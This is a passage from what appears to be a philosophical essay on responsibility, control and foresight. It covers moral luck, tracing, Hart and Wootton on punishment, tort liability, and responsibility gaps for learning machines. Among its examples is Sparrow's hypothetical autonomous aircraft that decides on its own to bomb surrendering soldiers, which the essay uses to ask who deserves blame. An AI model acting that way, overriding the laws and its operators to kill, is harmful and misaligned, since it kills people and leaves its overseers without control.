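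Sartorio's side has the most trouble when several people contribute. In one of her examples, she presses a button to set off an explosion; in another, the explosion requires three people to press three buttons. Her contribution seems smaller in the second case, and she suggests that her responsibility is smaller too. If it took a thousand people, she would have hardly any responsibility. Yet she wanted the explosion just as much and did just as much to bring it about. It seems odd that she could reduce her blame by finding more accomplices.

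An old puzzle about a traveller in the desert illustrates a similar point. One enemy replaces the water in his canteen with poison. A second enemy, who does not know this, steals the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Philosophers still argue about which of them caused his death, since he never drank the poison and the thief took away only poison, but almost everyone would blame both without settling that question. In the version Talbert discusses, the poison also kills by dehydration, so how fast it would have worked determines whether the thief hastened or delayed the death, but it surely doesn't affect the thief's blame.

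These cases count against measuring blame by the size of someone's causal contribution. They are weaker evidence against Sartorio's basic principle, which doesn't mention degrees. She has doubted that causation comes in degrees, and if it doesn't, each of the thousand people could be fully responsible for the explosion. The traveller's case is harder for her, because we can't use her principle to decide who is responsible for his death until we settle what caused it. She could still blame both enemies for trying to kill him, but that would be blame for the attempt, not for the death. Talbert thinks blame for the attempt is enough.

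Talbert has to explain why nearly everyone blames the killer more. He says a death draws attention to the motives behind it, and people tend to imagine worse attitudes in someone who has caused harm. This is plausible for onlookers but less convincing for another of Nagel's examples, a parent who leaves a baby in the bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that if not she has only been careless. She knows what her attitude was, so she is not imagining a worse one. Talbert could reply that she is foreseeing her grief and mistaking it for guilt, or that "awful" describes what happened and not how blameworthy she is. But many parents would think the guilt was deserved.

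Gerald Lang tries to show how the outcome could make a person's attitude worse. In his example, Akira and Dylan each press one of two buttons at random, knowing that either will injure someone. Akira's button breaks a stranger's arm, and Dylan's kills ten people. Lang thinks the deaths make Dylan's intention morally worse than Akira's. Talbert agrees that Dylan's intention is more regrettable but denies that it showed more disregard for anyone. Talbert seems right, since Akira and Dylan did not differ until the buttons took effect.

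Others accept that luck changes what people are responsible for but not how responsible they are. Michael Zimmerman says that the killer is responsible for one more thing than the assassin who missed, but to the same degree, because both would have killed if circumstances had allowed. But most decent people would probably have done something terrible in some other situation, such as Nazi Germany, so on this view they would be to blame for that as well. Talbert avoids this problem by considering only the motives and intentions that a person actually had.

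Talbert and Demirtas have the better case on intended harm. They can also partly explain the intuition that outcomes matter, because both allow that causing harm can create duties. Suzy should make amends to Sally, while Billy and Timmy have nobody to make amends to. As Demirtas points out, such a duty does not require blame, so it can also fall on someone like the customer who broke the vase. Negligence is less clear, because the careless parent's slight disregard seems to explain only a small part of the guilt people expect her to feel.

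If Talbert is right, blame does not depend on having controlled an outcome. But his argument doesn't support the control principle, since people's lack of control over outcomes is not his reason for treating outcomes as irrelevant to blame. This protects him from Nagel's challenge, because he can blame a cruel man for his cruelty without first showing that the man controlled how he became cruel.

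### The drunk driver

A woman gets very drunk, drives home and hits a cyclist. By then she can barely steer, and she does not know the cyclist is there. She seems to have neither control nor foresight, but almost everyone blames her. The usual explanation is *tracing*, which bases responsibility for a later event on an earlier choice the person made with control and foresight. In her case, that choice might be to keep drinking when she knew she would be driving home.

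A drunk driver may still have had guidance control at the wheel if she would have pulled over on seeing a police car and could still recognise a fair range of reasons. Tracing is needed to explain a driver's responsibility only if she was too drunk even for that.

Demirtas argues that looking back in this way is not unusual. Suppose someone knocks Suzy out after she has thrown the rock but before it hits Sally. Suzy has no control or awareness when Sally is injured, but nobody would excuse her. This is a good reply to the view that control must last until the harm occurs. The comparison is not exact, though, because Suzy has nothing left to do once she has thrown the rock, while the drunk driver still has to find her keys, start the car and choose a road. When the driver picks up her glass, she therefore has to foresee her own later conduct as well as its effects.

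The role of tracing depends on whether outcomes affect blame. Talbert and Demirtas hold that tracing only identifies the choice that people should blame the drunk driver for. In their view, the driver who injured the cyclist is no more to blame than another guest who drank as much, drove home just as badly and met nobody on the road. On Sartorio's principle, responsibility can pass from the drinking to the driving and from the driving to the cyclist's injury, so the other guest is responsible for less.

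A trace can go back only to a time when the driver could foresee a collision. At ten o'clock, when she orders another drink with her car parked outside and no other way home, she can foresee one even by the strict standard of Zimmerman and Vargas, who require her to believe that an event of that specific kind might happen. At seven, when she sets out for the party, whether she can foresee one depends on her history and her plans. If she has driven home drunk from the last three parties, she should know the risk of taking the car. If she rarely drinks and plans to leave the car there overnight, she has no particular reason to expect a collision. Fischer and Tognazzini's looser standard might allow the trace to go back a little further. Neither standard allows it to reach her first glass of wine at eighteen, although she chose to drink it and might never have hit the cyclist otherwise.

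Sartorio's principle needs care because it can be applied one link at a time. Going to the party made it likely that the woman would drink, drinking made it likely that she would drive drunk, and driving drunk made a collision likely. If each event only had to be foreseeable from the one before, responsibility could pass from accepting the invitation to injuring the cyclist, even if nothing at seven o'clock suggested that anyone would get hurt. To prevent this, we must require that when she made the choice to which we trace her responsibility, she knew or should have known that it risked an injury on the road. If another guest had secretly poured vodka into her orange juice, and she had driven off before noticing anything wrong, she would have made no such choice, even though she drank the juice voluntarily.

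## Control and foresight in criminal and civil law

If a drunk driver hits a cyclist, a criminal court can send her to prison and a civil court can order her to compensate him. People usually have to meet something close to the control condition to be imprisoned, but they often have to pay compensation for harm they could neither control nor foresee.

### Whom the state may punish

Hart thought that the reason for having criminal punishment is that it reduces crime. Unlike retributivists, who think that the guilty deserve to suffer, he saw nothing good in a criminal's suffering as such. But he separated the purpose of the system from the question of whom it may punish, so his view does not imply that courts should punish anyone whose punishment would prevent enough crime. On his account, courts may punish only people who, when they acted, had "the normal capacities, physical and mental, for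 doing what the law requires" and a fair opportunity to use them. Gardner (2008) points out in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that this rule only removes an objection to punishing the guilty, and that the reason to punish them still has to come from the crime that punishment prevents.

Hart based the rule on freedom. In his essay on excuses, he compares them with the rules that invalidate wills, contracts and marriages. A contract signed at gunpoint does not bind the signer, because enforcing it would not carry out the signer's choice. Criminal law with excuses is likewise a "choosing system", in which people can find out the penalty for breaking the law and then decide whether to break it. Matravers and Cocoru's *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility* sets out three benefits that Hart claimed for this system. People can predict when the law will interfere with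 them, since they know roughly what they are likely to do on purpose but not what they will do by accident. Their own choices help to determine whether they go to prison. And anyone who goes to prison has at least had whatever satisfaction the crime brought. The last benefit is rather weak, because a driver who kills someone while reading a message has gained almost nothing by it.

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had explained excuses differently. He thought it pointless to punish people who were insane or made a mistake, because no threat could have deterred them. Hart replies that punishing them might still deter others, such as people who now commit crimes in the hope of faking an excuse. If it did, Bentham's objection would fail, but Hart would still think the punishment unfair.

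Jerome Hall, an American criminal lawyer, thought that excuses matter because only moral wrongdoers deserve punishment. Hart's counterexample is a law protecting a state monopoly of road or rail transport. People may disagree about whether breaking such a law is morally wrong, but it would clearly be unjust to punish someone who broke it by accident. For Hart, fair punishment requires that the offender could have obeyed the law, not that he did something morally wrong.

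### Wootton's alternative

Barbara Wootton, a social scientist who sat for many years as a London magistrate, agreed with Hart that criminal law should prevent crime, but thought he had missed what this implied. In the lectures published as *Crime and the Criminal Law* (Wootton, 1963), she argued that courts consider *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that most serious crimes require, at the wrong stage. A court should first decide only whether the accused did what the law forbids. She observed that a man is equally dead whether someone stabbed him or an incompetent motorist ran him over. After conviction, the court should consider the offender's state of mind to decide how to prevent a repetition, which might call for prison, medical treatment or no action at all.

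Wootton's best evidence came from driving offences. In 1961 courts convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving, more than five times as many as they convicted of murder. Few drivers mean to cause an accident, so a legal system preoccupied with wickedness would neglect a major cause of death. She did not propose to change every offence at once, and she admitted that some, such as theft, would be hard to define without mentioning intention.

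Wootton also doubted that anyone could tell who had been able to obey the law. Matravers and Cocoru describe how she used the case of Byrne, who had murdered a young woman at a youth hostel. Byrne had violent sexual desires that he found difficult or impossible to control, and the horror of the crime was part of the evidence for this. The appeal court accepted that science could not distinguish a man who did not resist his impulse from one who could not resist it. Wootton concluded that courts should stop trying to make this distinction.

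Her scheme would change the outcome for the driver who had her first seizure at the wheel. A court would convict the driver and then ask whether she needed treatment and should keep her licence.

### Hart's replies

Hart's main reply was that people can pursue an aim within limits. Someone can try to save as much money as possible without stealing any, and a state can reduce crime as far as it can without punishing those who couldn't have obeyed. This answers Wootton's charge that it is illogical to combine a preventive aim with a requirement of guilt. But it doesn't show that the limit is worth the extra crime it allows, so Hart added some practical objections.

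- Every accidental blow would become a possible matter for the authorities, because the person who struck it might need treatment. Officials would interfere more often in people's lives, and people would find it harder to predict when.
- A conviction expresses public condemnation. As long as it does, it is unfair to convict people who could not help what they did. If it stopped doing so, the law would lose some of its power to deter.
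- Some crimes cannot be defined without a state of mind. Someone who stirs white powder into a friend's tea may be attempting murder or adding sugar, depending on what she thinks the powder is.

Matravers and Cocoru think the point about attempts is strong, since anyone who wants to prevent murders will also want to stop people who try to commit them and fail. Wootton could keep intention in the definition of attempts, but then she would have to accept some inquiry into guilt before conviction. They find the claim about deterrence less convincing. Hart offered no evidence for it, and Wootton later called it naive when another critic made it.

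Another reply to Wootton is that much of the prevention she wanted doesn't require the criminal courts. For example, a licensing authority can, on medical grounds, stop the driver who had the seizure from driving, without convicting her of anything.

Hart was less confident that courts can judge a person's capacities. He argued that they consider much more than the crime, including its circumstances and the offender's history. But he doubted that juries understood much of the psychiatric evidence, and was willing to postpone the whole question of mental abnormality until after conviction. This was a large concession, because a court would convict some people before asking whether they had the capacities that Hart himself thought make it fair to punish anyone. He still wanted courts to decide defences of accident and mistake before conviction.

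Matravers and Cocoru judge that Hart had the stronger argument, but they note that the law has moved some way towards Wootton's position. *Strict liability* offences, for which the prosecution does not have to prove a guilty mind, have continued to increase in number, especially in the regulation of food, drugs and industry.

### The voluntary act

Even strict liability offences usually require some control. The prosecution must normally show that the accused either performed a *voluntary act* or failed to do something he was physically able to do. Reflexes, spasms and movements made while unconscious are not voluntary acts. Wootton reports the argument that a driver who loses consciousness in a seizure is no longer driving, and so cannot be guilty of a driving offence. The argument does not apply to a driver who falls asleep, because sleep comes on gradually and he had both time to stop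 and a duty to do so.

The voluntary act requirement is easier to satisfy than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it requires control over the body, not over the outcome. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint acts voluntarily, so she must rely on the separate defence of duress. A driver skidding on ice also acts voluntarily when she turns the wheel, even if she cannot control where the car goes.

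Some legal theorists have defined a voluntary movement as one caused by a desire to move one's muscles. Hart rejected this definition, as Gardner notes. People seldom think about their muscles when they act, and a signalman who forgets to lower a barrier may not have moved any. Hart proposed instead that a movement is involuntary if it is not part of anything the person thinks of himself as doing. A driver whose leg jerks in a spasm does not think of herself as pressing the accelerator.

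Courts sometimes look for an earlier voluntary act. In the New York case *People v. Decina* (1956), Decina, who knew he was prone to seizures, had one while driving, and his car killed four schoolgirls. The state's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with criminal negligence because he had chosen to drive with that knowledge. This is a legal use of tracing, and it distinguishes Decina from the Italian driver, who had no warning.

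A few courts have ignored the requirement. In *R v Larsonneur* (1933), Irish police handed a French woman over to the British police, who brought her into England in custody, and an English court convicted her of being there without permission. In *Martin v. State* (1944), an Alabama court more sensibly overturned a man's conviction for being drunk on a highway, because officers had taken him there from his home.

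### Failing to think

Negligence is harder to reconcile with the control condition, because a careless person may never have thought of the danger. Some criminal lawyers argue that courts should punish only people who intended harm or knew they were risking it. Hart disagreed. When someone breaks a vase and says he just didn't think, people often reject this excuse and reply that he should have thought.

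Hart explained this through capacity. A person with normal faculties can stop, look around and remember what he is carrying, even if on this occasion he does not. It is then as true to say of him "he could have thought about it" as it is to say of a deliberate criminal "he could have done otherwise". Hart would excuse him if there were evidence that his memory is defective, or that he cannot tell dangerous situations from safe ones. So a court should ask both whether the accused fell below the standard of a reasonable person and whether he had the capacity to meet it. Lacey quotes Hart's observation that people blame one another for such inattention "a hundred times a day".

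Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, objects that capacity is not enough for blame. Developing an argument by the legal theorist Andrew Simester, he says that someone who lacked the capacity to notice a danger is not to blame, and that someone who had the capacity but failed to use it is to blame only if the failure reflects badly on them.

Greenberg's main example is the American case *State v. Williams* (1971). Two Native American parents thought their infant son had a toothache. They also feared that if they took him to a doctor, the authorities would take him away, as they readily did with Native American children at the time. The tooth became gangrenous and the boy died. A court convicted the parents of manslaughter. They had recognised illness in their son before and taken him to a doctor, so they seem to have had the capacity Hart requires, but Greenberg thinks they were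 not to blame.

He compares them with Sam and Tiffany, a fictional couple he takes from the legal scholar Stephen Garvey. Their child is just as ill, but they fail to realise how serious it is because they are busy planning a big party. Both couples could have seen the danger but didn't. Sam and Tiffany are to blame because their failure shows how little they cared about their child.

Hart's defenders could say that the Williamses had the capacity but no fair opportunity to use it. Greenberg replies that this explanation is empty unless they can say what makes an opportunity fair without relying on their verdict about blame. In this case, they could point out that parents who risk losing their child by visiting a doctor do not have the same opportunity as parents who risk nothing, and that the state made the visit risky. This answer won't work for another of Greenberg's examples, in which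 a philosopher forgets to buy milk because he is thinking about a paper.

Marcia Baron defends Hart differently. She holds that people who do wrong are culpable unless they have an excuse, so Hart doesn't need to find anything else that counts against them. Greenberg thinks the Williamses' case is a counterexample. He proposes that blame for negligence requires both capacity and too little concern for others.

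Hart might have been unmoved by this, since he was asking whom it is fair to punish, not who is wicked. But his reply to Wootton relied on the public condemnation that goes with a conviction. If condemnation is a reason not to convict people who couldn't have obeyed the law, it is also a reason to hesitate to convict people who could have obeyed but whose failure shows nothing bad about them. Greenberg's own test also conflicts with a common judgment. A surgeon who cares deeply about her patient can leave a swab inside him in a moment of distraction, and many people would blame her at least a little.

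English law deals with part of the problem by requiring *gross* negligence for manslaughter. Jurors must find the carelessness bad enough to count as a crime, which is close to asking them to convict if they think they should. Matravers and Cocoru describe a Sheffield caretaker who removed a broken pane of glass on the fourth floor and failed to board up the gap. He was by all accounts hard-working but overstretched after staff cuts. A small girl fell through the gap and died, and he went to prison for four years. If she had played somewhere else, his mistake would not have come before a criminal court.

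### Paying without being at fault

Greenberg does not extend his objection to *tort*, the part of civil law under which people claim compensation for wrongs. He thinks it can be proper to make a careless person pay even if his carelessness shows nothing bad about him. In a related question about Hart, Gardner asks why fairness should restrict punishment so much more than compensation, when a damages award can hurt a person more than a fine. Part of his answer is that a court intends the person it punishes to suffer, whereas when it awards damages it intends the victim to receive the money, and the payer's hardship is a side effect.

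This helps explain why English civil courts do not ask Hart's question about the defendant's own capacities. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, which she could not yet have met. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that a learner may not be morally at fault, and gave weight to her insurance.

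Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. Many legal systems apply it to manufacturers of defective products. Justice Roger Traynor made an early argument for this in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a California case about a waitress whose hand was injured when a bottle exploded. Traynor argued that the manufacturer is best placed to reduce the danger and that a customer can seldom prove what went wrong in a factory. He also argued that the company can insure against such injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the drink, whereas the injured person might otherwise bear the whole loss.

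The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) shows that such liability can extend to harm the defendant could not control. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which bags did. They could therefore foresee the general danger but not control whether a particular patient became infected. The High Court held them liable anyway, because the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. The law allowed a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the judge held that it did not cover a risk already known to exist.

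A similar rule applies to dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. The usual justification is that someone who brings an unusual danger into a neighbourhood for his own benefit should bear its costs, rather than neighbours who gain nothing. Holding him liable on this ground does not imply that he was wrong to build the reservoir.

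Strict liability can still require foresight. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled over many years seeped into a borehole more than a mile away and made the water unfit to supply. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the tannery did not have to pay under the rule in *Rylands*, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. A careful owner who loses control of something dangerous may still be liable under the rule, but only for foreseeable kinds of harm.

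*Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong. If a bakery's delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist during his round, the bakery has to pay even if it chose and trained him well. The rule removes the need to find fault in the employer, but the driver must normally have committed a wrong.

Courts once explained vicarious liability largely by the employer's control over how employees worked. That explanation never fitted skilled workers well, since a hospital manager cannot tell a surgeon where to cut. In a 2012 case about abuse at a residential school, *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society*, Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court said that control now matters mainly because an employer can direct what an employee does, even if it cannot direct how he does it. His other reasons for holding employers liable were that the employee acts on the employer's behalf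 and as part of its business, the employer created the risk by giving him the work, and the employer is more likely to have money or insurance.

These reasons have limits. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a vendetta against the company and not doing its business. His job had given him access to the data, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable.

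### What has to be foreseeable

In ordinary negligence claims, a careless defendant is liable only for certain consequences. For forty years English law followed *Re Polemis* (1921), in which workmen dropped a plank into a ship's hold and started a fire that destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the people who had hired the ship were answerable for the workmen and had to pay for the damage because it resulted directly from carelessness.

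The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The ship's engineers carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge had found that the engineers could not have been expected to know that furnace oil would burn on water. Damages depend on whether the harm is "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", according to the judgment as quoted in the case summary *Foreseeability Standard to Establish Negligence*. The wharf's owners therefore lost their claim for the fire damage, although a reasonable person could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

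The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, decided in 1966, they won. The judges in the first case had found the fire unforeseeable, but the evidence in the second showed that a qualified ship's engineer would have known the oil might catch fire, though this was unlikely, and that stopping the spill would have cost nothing. In the first case, the wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own men had been welding above the oil, so the argument would have implied that they had been careless too, and in New South Wales at that time this could have defeated their whole claim.

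*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) settled how precisely the harm must be foreseeable. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, surrounded by paraffin lamps, while they took a tea break. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in. A lamp fell into the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy suffered severe burns. The lower courts dismissed his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because the workmen should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the boy's burns were much worse than anyone would have expected and happened in an unusual way.

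The result depends on how a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt a minute or two later, burning a man nearby. The Court of Appeal agreed that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as something different, so the injured man lost. If the judges had described the harm only as burns, as in *Hughes*, he might well have won. Philosophers have the same difficulty with John and the treadmill.

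### When morality asks for less, or more

The reasonable person in these cases is imaginary, so a court can hold that harm was foreseeable without showing that the defendant thought of it or was clever enough to. Moral blame seems to depend much more on what the particular person could have noticed. Morality and civil law therefore differ on the learner driver, and perhaps also on the blood suppliers, whom few people would blame for missing an infection that was undetectable at the time.

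Vincent's scheme allows for such results. When a court orders the bakery to pay, its reasons concern who should bear a loss that has already happened. Someone has to bear that loss, and if nobody else does, the cyclist will. Blame is different because nobody has to be blamed for an accident, and having insurance is no reason to be blamed for one.

The law can also require more than morality does before it holds someone responsible. The engineers of the *Wagon Mound* were careless, and people could blame them for that whether or not the oil caught fire. Most people would think John did something terrible by ignoring the child in the sea, but he committed no crime, because strangers generally have no duty to attempt a rescue under English law. If he were the child's father, prosecutors could charge him with manslaughter, but the charge would probably fail if sharks would have stopped him from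 reaching the child.

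## The argument that no one controls what a learning machine does

When an ordinary machine does harm, people usually know whom to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) attributes this to the machine's operating manual, written or unwritten, which gives the operator control by describing how the machine will behave. If a man burns down his house with a candle that burned normally, he is responsible, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect a candle to explode when they use it.

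Matthias argues that no manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, software runs a group of lifts in an office tower and learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it may learn to leave idle lifts there, which it then has to unlearn when the conference ends. The software might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting at great cost to her firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have predicted what the lifts would do that morning.

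With the steps that later writers made explicit, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. No person controls or can foresee what a learning machine does once it is in use.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Blame is nevertheless fitting for some of what such machines do.
5. So there are harms for which blame is fitting although it would be unfair to blame anyone.

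Matthias spends most of his paper on the second premise. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers find out what it does by testing it. If it also learns while in use, it changes after the tests, and their results may no longer apply. If it acts far away, its makers may hear of a fault only long afterwards. Because it learns by trying things out, they have to accept some errors for it to work at all.

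Matthias says much less about why blame would be fitting, and the argument needs that premise. Without it, the other premises show only that nobody is responsible, which is true of many accidents. In one of his own examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible, and that society shares such costs through taxes and insurance. In his next example, the vehicle steers itself by comparing the ground ahead with pictures of ground it has already crossed, and it also falls into a hole. It is hard to see why anyone should want someone to blame in the second case if they didn't in the first.

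### The aircraft and the surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes a case in which blame seems much more fitting. An aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

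Sparrow considers who could be tried instead. The programmers might not be responsible if they warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do, because an autonomous system can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer is a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to the weapons of his day, but not to one that really chooses its own targets. The last candidate is the aircraft itself, but he doubts that anyone could punish it, since punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move other people to pity.

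He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. He argues that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. An army could simply declare the officer responsible, but then it might punish her for something she did not control.

Sparrow's comparison with parents does not help him much. Parents are not responsible for what their adult children do because the children now answer for themselves, but nobody takes over responsibility from the programmers in that way. His comparison with child soldiers is closer. Child soldiers make real decisions, and their commanders do not fully control them, but they are too young to be fully responsible. Sparrow adds that they need not be unreliable, since a child assassin may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped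 from a great height.

But if the commander gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, most people will blame the commander for the massacre that follows, and more so because he couldn't control the boy. Sparrow could reply that they are blaming him for sending the boy and not for each killing. Perhaps they are, but once they have blamed him for knowingly exposing a village to a massacre, there doesn't seem to be much blame left to assign.

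### Three kinds of foresight

The premise that nobody can foresee what a learning machine does covers three different things that a person might foresee. Before Jacinta's self-driving car hit the child in the shadows, an engineer might have foreseen:

- the act: this car will hit this child on this street;
- the kind of act: cars like this will sometimes detect people late when shadows stripe the road;
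- the chance of such acts: cars like this will injure someone about once in so many million miles.

Matthias's lifts show that foreseeing the act is often impossible. The engineer could still have foreseen both the kind and the chance.

Suppose a system makes an average of one harmful error per 10,000 decisions, and its errors are independent of one another. In a million decisions, the expected number of errors is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100, and the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120. The chance of no errors is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000, which is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. It is therefore nearly certain that the system will make errors, but no one can foresee which decisions will be wrong, because the chance of an error on any particular decision is only 0.01 per cent.

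The answer also depends on how much someone uses the system. At one error per million decisions, a customer who needs 10,000 decisions has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1 per cent, of seeing any error, so she can reasonably expect none. But if the developer has a thousand such customers, the system makes ten million decisions and the developer should expect about ten errors. The chance of no errors is roughly 1 in 22,000. An error can therefore surprise the customer even though the developer should have expected it.

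Matthias anticipates this in a footnote. He grants that one can predict such machines statistically, but says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. He is right that it is no guarantee, but blame seldom requires one. If a food company knows that one jar in 10,000 contains broken glass and sells a million jars, it can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which hundred customers would get the glass.

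However, knowing the chance of harm isn't enough for blame. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers have set it to miss almost no cancers, which means it gives more false alarms. They know it will frighten some healthy people, but they may still be right to offer it. Matthias says that society has chosen a risky technology here because the benefits seem greater than the risks. If so, nobody is to blame for a false alarm because the risk was worth taking, not because it was unforeseen.

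Control works similarly. A developer can't choose which decisions will go wrong, but can affect how many do. A check that catches nine errors out of ten would reduce the 100 errors to ten, and so would using the system for only a tenth of the decisions. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* counts the ability to make an accident less likely as a kind of causal control over the outcome. The control condition doesn't require complete control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to today's AI agents and points out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of them, but this doesn't show that they fail the condition.

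The calculation makes the developer's position look easier than it is, because someone first has to measure the error rate. A thousand tests without an error prove very little, since a system that errs once in 10,000 decisions would pass them all about 90 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without an error. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the system must not change afterwards, which is where Matthias's point about learning is strongest. Many current systems stop learning before release, so the tested system is the one people use, but users then give it tasks that no tester thought of.

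Errors may also come in batches. For example, a new road sign might confuse every car in a fleet. If such events happen on average once per million decisions and cause 100 errors each, the average is still 100 errors per million decisions, but there is now a 37 per cent chance that the first million will contain none. A developer who takes the absence of errors as proof of safety could be badly mistaken.

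### When nobody thought of that kind of failure

Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, could learn new ways of walking. Matthias imagines a later version that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then gallops into a small child. Suppose nobody at Sony had considered that a robot might change its gait to save power. Would this kind of failure have been unforeseeable?

As with the burned boy in Edinburgh and the man beside the vat, the answer depends on how one describes the harm. Very few people would have predicted that the robot would gallop to save its battery, but anyone who builds a robot that develops its own movements should foresee that it might move in an unplanned way and run into somebody. One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask what precautions each would have supported. An engineer who expects only some unspecified surprise can't write a rule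 against galloping, but she can limit the motor's speed. The vague description is enough to support that precaution, which protects the child whatever makes the robot speed up.

If Sony had limited the robot's speed, tested it in family homes and watched the first sales closely, and the robot still hurt someone in a way these precautions could not have prevented, nobody would seem to be to blame. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks, takes a similar view of what it calls emergent harms. If the makers of a tool could not have foreseen or prevented a harm, there is less basis for blaming them, but they may still have helped to cause it and have duties that come with their role. Sony, for instance, would have to find out what happened and warn other owners.

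Much of this would be true of an older machine. People can call the eruption of the vat an accident without feeling that a culprit is missing. A learning machine, however, selects what it does, so if it does something as ugly as bombing prisoners, people will react as they would to a crime. They will strongly want a culprit, but that doesn't show that there ought to be one.

The other difference counts against the makers. The owners of the vat had no particular reason to think they were missing something important about their liquid. Anyone who sells a machine that learns by trial and error knows that it will try things they have not thought of, so they owe more general precautions than the owners of the vat did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accepts that unpredictable conduct may make control difficult or even impossible, but argues that this doesn't prevent regulators from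 holding companies to account, because legal responsibility depends on foreseeable risks and the precautions taken against them.

### What would a machine's autonomy excuse?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur. In his example, an engineer builds, programs and launches an autonomous vehicle alone. She can't predict what it will do and makes no effort to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is obviously to blame, and would be even more so if she had known the risk was high or had wanted people to get hurt. So a gap can occur only when everyone involved took proper care. Königs then asks what conduct would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. He doesn't deny that such conduct could exist, but he thinks nobody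 has identified any.

Sparrow's aircraft example doesn't meet the challenge, because it compares officers who did different things. An officer who orders the bombing of prisoners is guilty, while an officer who carefully sends out an aircraft that then decides to bomb them may not be. The example may still explain why people feel that something has gone missing. As people hand more decisions to machines, fewer terrible outcomes will be ones that a person chose, even if everyone is judged by the same standard as before. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further than Königs and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent.

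Königs also doubts that a gap would do much harm. One worry is that people will stop being careful if nobody can blame them. He replies that careless people remain blameworthy and so have as much reason to take care as before. This is right in principle, but it assumes that other people can tell who was careless. If even careful developers sometimes fail to foresee harm, a careless developer can claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

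Königs replies to Sparrow that an attack either spares civilians or doesn't, whether or not anyone is responsible for it. He suggests that a government could show respect by putting up monuments to the people its autonomous weapons kill, or that the weapons' commanders could hold a minute's silence. This is a rather weak suggestion, because Sparrow says that the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and they wouldn't learn that from a monument. Königs has a better point when he says that the most powerful way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, it would be strange to insist on using a weapon that killed more so that someone could be blamed for each death.

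Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about the word "gap". Königs uses it for any case in which a machine's autonomy leaves nobody responsible, and he says that if the word implied a problem, his view would be that there are no gaps.

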